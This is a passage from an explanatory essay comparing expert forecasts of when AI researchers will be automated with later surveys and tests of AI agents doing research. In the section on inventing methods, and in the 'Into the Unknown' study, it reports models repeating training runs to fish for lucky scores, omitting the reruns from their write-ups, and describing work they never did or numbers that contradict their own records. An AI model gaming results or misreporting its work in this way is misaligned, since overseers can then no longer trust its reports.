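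Aschenbrenner also considers computing power the most important bottleneck. He argues that automated researchers could get ten times as much out of the same computers by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments better and testing more ideas at small scale. He credits his friend James Bradbury with a good counterargument, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute less to progress at the leading companies than their numbers would suggest. One obvious explanation is that academics have far less computing power, which tends to support the concern about the bottleneck.

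There is also a limit on how quickly the loop can repeat. Ord shows that if each round takes a fixed minimum time, progress can still be extremely fast, but it can't approach infinity at a particular date the way it does in some economic models. Large training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

### Does AI research come early or late?

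One reason to expect early automation is that AI researchers work on computers, so replacing them doesn't require robots. Aschenbrenner describes the job as reading papers, having ideas, testing them and interpreting the results. He adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple changes, such as adding a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a sensible range. Chan and colleagues make what is probably a stronger argument, that much of AI research has clear measures of success, so an AI system can try a change, see whether it helped and learn from the result. AI companies also have unusually good data on their own work and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

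Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. They write that most of a researcher's tasks aren't "reasoning tasks". The job also requires acting independently, working with more than text and keeping track of a long project. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil also thinks agency and common sense are harder for AI than specialised skills like mathematics and coding. If so, rapid progress on coding problems may be a poor guide to when AI can run a research programme.

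The disagreement depends partly on how much of research is easy to score. A program can quickly measure whether a small model has improved. Finding out whether the same idea works in the largest models may take an expensive experiment, and there is no immediate way to score the choice of which question deserves that experiment. The argument for early automation is therefore strongest for most everyday research work and weakest for the part that would keep a human researcher employed, and the survey's "AI researcher" question covered both.

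Erdil and Barnett also argue that once AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. This suggests a different explanation for the survey result. AI research might come last because a machine that can do it can do nearly everything, and the remaining jobs would follow almost immediately.

The 2016 medians don't fit this explanation. Respondents expected the automation of all jobs to come 25 years after that of AI researchers at the 10% probability level, 40 years after at 50% and 100 years after at 90%. The aggregate forecasts for all jobs and for AI researchers are closer together, but they rely heavily on extrapolated curves and contradict each other for one region.

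Erdil and Barnett's claim could still be right, since it covers most other jobs rather than all of them, and a few exceptions could account for the whole gap. But respondents don't seem to have had this claim in mind. The typical respondent named a job that would take twice as long to automate as AI research, and someone who thought an automated researcher could soon do everything would have had no reason to name such a job.

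## What have later surveys, forecasts and tests of AI on research work shown?

By December 2026, AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics about 24 years earlier than survey respondents had expected. But in published tests, it still could not complete an open-ended research project with a result that experts would accept. Both findings are relevant to the forecast for automating AI researchers, because their job includes both problems with checkable answers and long projects without them.

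### The four jobs ten years on

The 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts were for mid-2026. In the fixed-years group, the median answers gave a 50% chance that a truck driver's job would be fully automatable by then, and a 0% chance for an AI researcher's. Machines can now do parts of all four jobs, but there appears to be no public demonstration of a machine doing any of them in full, better and more cheaply than people. The 0% forecast for AI researchers has held up so far. The aggregate dates for the other three jobs (2027, 2031 and 2053) are still in the future.

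Truck driving has the nearest forecast date. In May 2025 the self-driving company Aurora announced that its trucks were hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. The observer didn't drive, so the change didn't affect what the truck could do, which is all the survey asked about. But a fixed motorway route is only a small part of the job, which also includes city streets, bad weather, loading docks and breakdowns.

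Surgery is further from being automated. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 that their robot had completed one stage of a gallbladder removal, without human control, on eight organs taken from pigs. Operating on a living patient is harder because the patient bleeds and breathes, and a surgeon also has to decide whether to operate.

Folding laundry, one of the survey's tasks, is a useful marker of progress in automating retail work. In 2016 respondents expected a machine to do it as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee within about six years. In 2023, after that period had passed, Grace and colleagues still listed laundry among the tasks that respondents expected machines to manage within the next ten years.

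In early 2023, AI Impacts checked the 2016 forecasts that had already come due. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* found that respondents had been somewhat good at predicting which areas would advance fastest, but text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. If those errors persist, the gap between the automation dates for surgeons and AI researchers will narrow and could reverse, because surgery requires robotics while AI research mostly involves text and code.

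### Mathematics came early

The survey's research-like tasks are easier to score than its jobs. These are the years by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing each one:

| Task | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | about 2030 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 |
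| Solve a long-standing open problem | not asked | 2050 |
| Write a machine learning paper fit for a leading conference | not asked | 2042 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | not asked | 2035 |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The result came more than two decades earlier than the 2016 forecast. Respondents in 2023 had already forecast a much earlier date, which removed most of the error.

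On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer has checked the proof. The survey's version of this task requires a machine to solve such a problem "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result may not meet the survey's wording. Even so, the survey's respondents, who gave about even odds of a machine doing this by 2050, would have been wrong by a wide margin.

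Respondents also got the order wrong. They expected a bestselling novel some 20 years before the solution of an open problem, and the mathematics arrived before even the novel's date. (A bestseller needs a publisher, publicity and willing readers, so the lack of one wouldn't prove that AI can't write it.)

The theorem-proving task is harder to score. Grace and colleagues worded it so that the machine must work "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with the theorems. OpenAI's agents had two advantages that much of AI research lacks. They didn't have to find a good question, because mathematicians had known for generations that the Navier–Stokes problem was worth solving, and they worked in a field where a computer can confirm that an answer is right.

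### Can AI write a machine learning paper?

On a generous reading, AI completed the survey's paper-writing task in 2025, 17 years earlier than forecast. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the main cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Anonymous reviewers at a conference workshop assessed three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, and scored one above the acceptance threshold. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi for its main proceedings, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

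Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on such acceptances. First, peer review at AI conferences is close to random for many papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Second, developers can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

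Their alternative is the "shadow evaluation". They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's result as if reviewing it for a conference.

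They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But they dismissed those ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

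Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Two of the team's leaders also acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. But the low grades have some independent support, since the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. Repeating one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

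### Can it invent a method, or copy one?

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a different part of the job, inventing a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the work of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access, and the researchers measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline it could match.

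Sol reached 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and accounting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. This matters almost as much as the low scores for whether AI can replace researchers, because someone still has to check all the work, which is part of a researcher's job.

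Newer models should have had an easier time, since their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too failed to match the published score. This last test is the closest one here to the survey's replication task, which respondents expected AI to be able to do by 2035. The result suggests that the models lack more than good ideas. However, the test covered only one method, and another paper might have been much easier to reproduce.

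*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that covers other sciences. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for following up existing papers, in fields from plasma physics to scientific machine learning. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every idea. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

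The integrity check was strict, and a paper failed if it failed a single item. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5, and the other six agents never passed. Some of Astra's lead may be due to grading its own work, but if the lead is real, honesty about results is improving quickly from one model to the next.

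The weaknesses in these tests are close to what researchers predicted. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles.

### What AI already does inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to *AI是怎么"自己教自己"的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to research on self-improving AI. According to the same guide, OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

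AI can write most of a company's code and still do only a small part of the job. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), another Chinese review of the field, reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human interaction. People still specify, correct and approve most of the work, so the AI is not "unaided", as the survey's definition requires.

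OpenAI also publishes a score for how well its models can contribute to AI research, including jobs such as debugging research systems and running machine learning experiments. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that the score rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks or the weights behind the score, so 57.9% doesn't mean that Sol can do 57.9% of a researcher's work. OpenAI's safety assessment in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

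A better measure would cover the whole job of AI research. Epoch AI has made a first attempt with a list of more than 60 tasks across six areas of an AI company's research, each rated from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it.

Another common measure is the length of the tasks AI can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) uses figures from the research group METR for tasks that AI completes half of the time. The length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four or five months. If that continued, AI would reach tasks that take a month of full-time work in about a year and a half. But these are mostly software tasks with a clear finish, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly at deciding when they were finished. A 50% success rate is also low for anyone who has to rely on the result.

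### What later surveys and forecasters expect

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey's AI researcher question with a similar sample since 2023. Later forecasts come from different groups of people and concern different events, with dates ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century.

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers when they expected HLMI, using the same definition as ESPAI. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 forecasters expected it by 2030, compared with an aggregate date of 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI. The 14 months between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but differences in recruitment probably explain more. The AI Digest found most of its forecasters through its newsletter and social media, whereas ESPAI invited conference authors whether or not they followed the subject.

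Those forecasters accurately predicted AI scores on AI research benchmarks a year ahead. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems, they predicted a score of 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the actual score was 1.13. This accuracy doesn't show that their date for HLMI is right, because people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about equally well.

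The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Past rounds have covered AI research and development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the April and May 2026 round, in which panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

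The panel's forecast covers every desk job, including AI research, so it is indirectly a forecast about AI researchers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that these jobs would be automated before 2100 and, if they are, a median year of 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that they aren't, the even-odds date is closer to the late 2050s. The panel's definition of automation has a looser cost requirement than ESPAI's and lets people keep a tenth of the tasks, but it must be met in every desk job rather than one. An expert could therefore expect AI researchers to be automated in the 2030s and still give 2050 because lawyers or managers would take longer.

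In an August 2025 pilot, METR and the same institute asked about the consequences of automation rather than its date. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could already beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Even then, neither group thought a threefold acceleration was likely. The sample was too small for the exact figures to mean much, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

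*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

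The sample leans heavily toward people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of them found through publications and workshops on self-improving AI or recommended by earlier participants. They also defined an AI system for automating research, for participants, as one that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. A system could meet that definition years before it could replace a single researcher.

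Among recent forecasts, the earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

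This is much closer to ESPAI's AI researcher question than the other forecasts are. It is stricter in requiring AI that can replace the best researchers, not just typical ones, but it doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than the people it replaces, as ESPAI does. Neither difference comes close to explaining a gap of at least 20 years from the date in the 2023 survey. A likelier explanation is that the AI Futures Project is a handful of full-time forecasters who already expected very fast progress, and who were writing three years later with evidence that nobody had in 2023.

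Other forecasters are less confident about 2027. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts on AI, puts the chance at roughly 30% that Google DeepMind will report crossing either of its two thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research by the end of that year. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.
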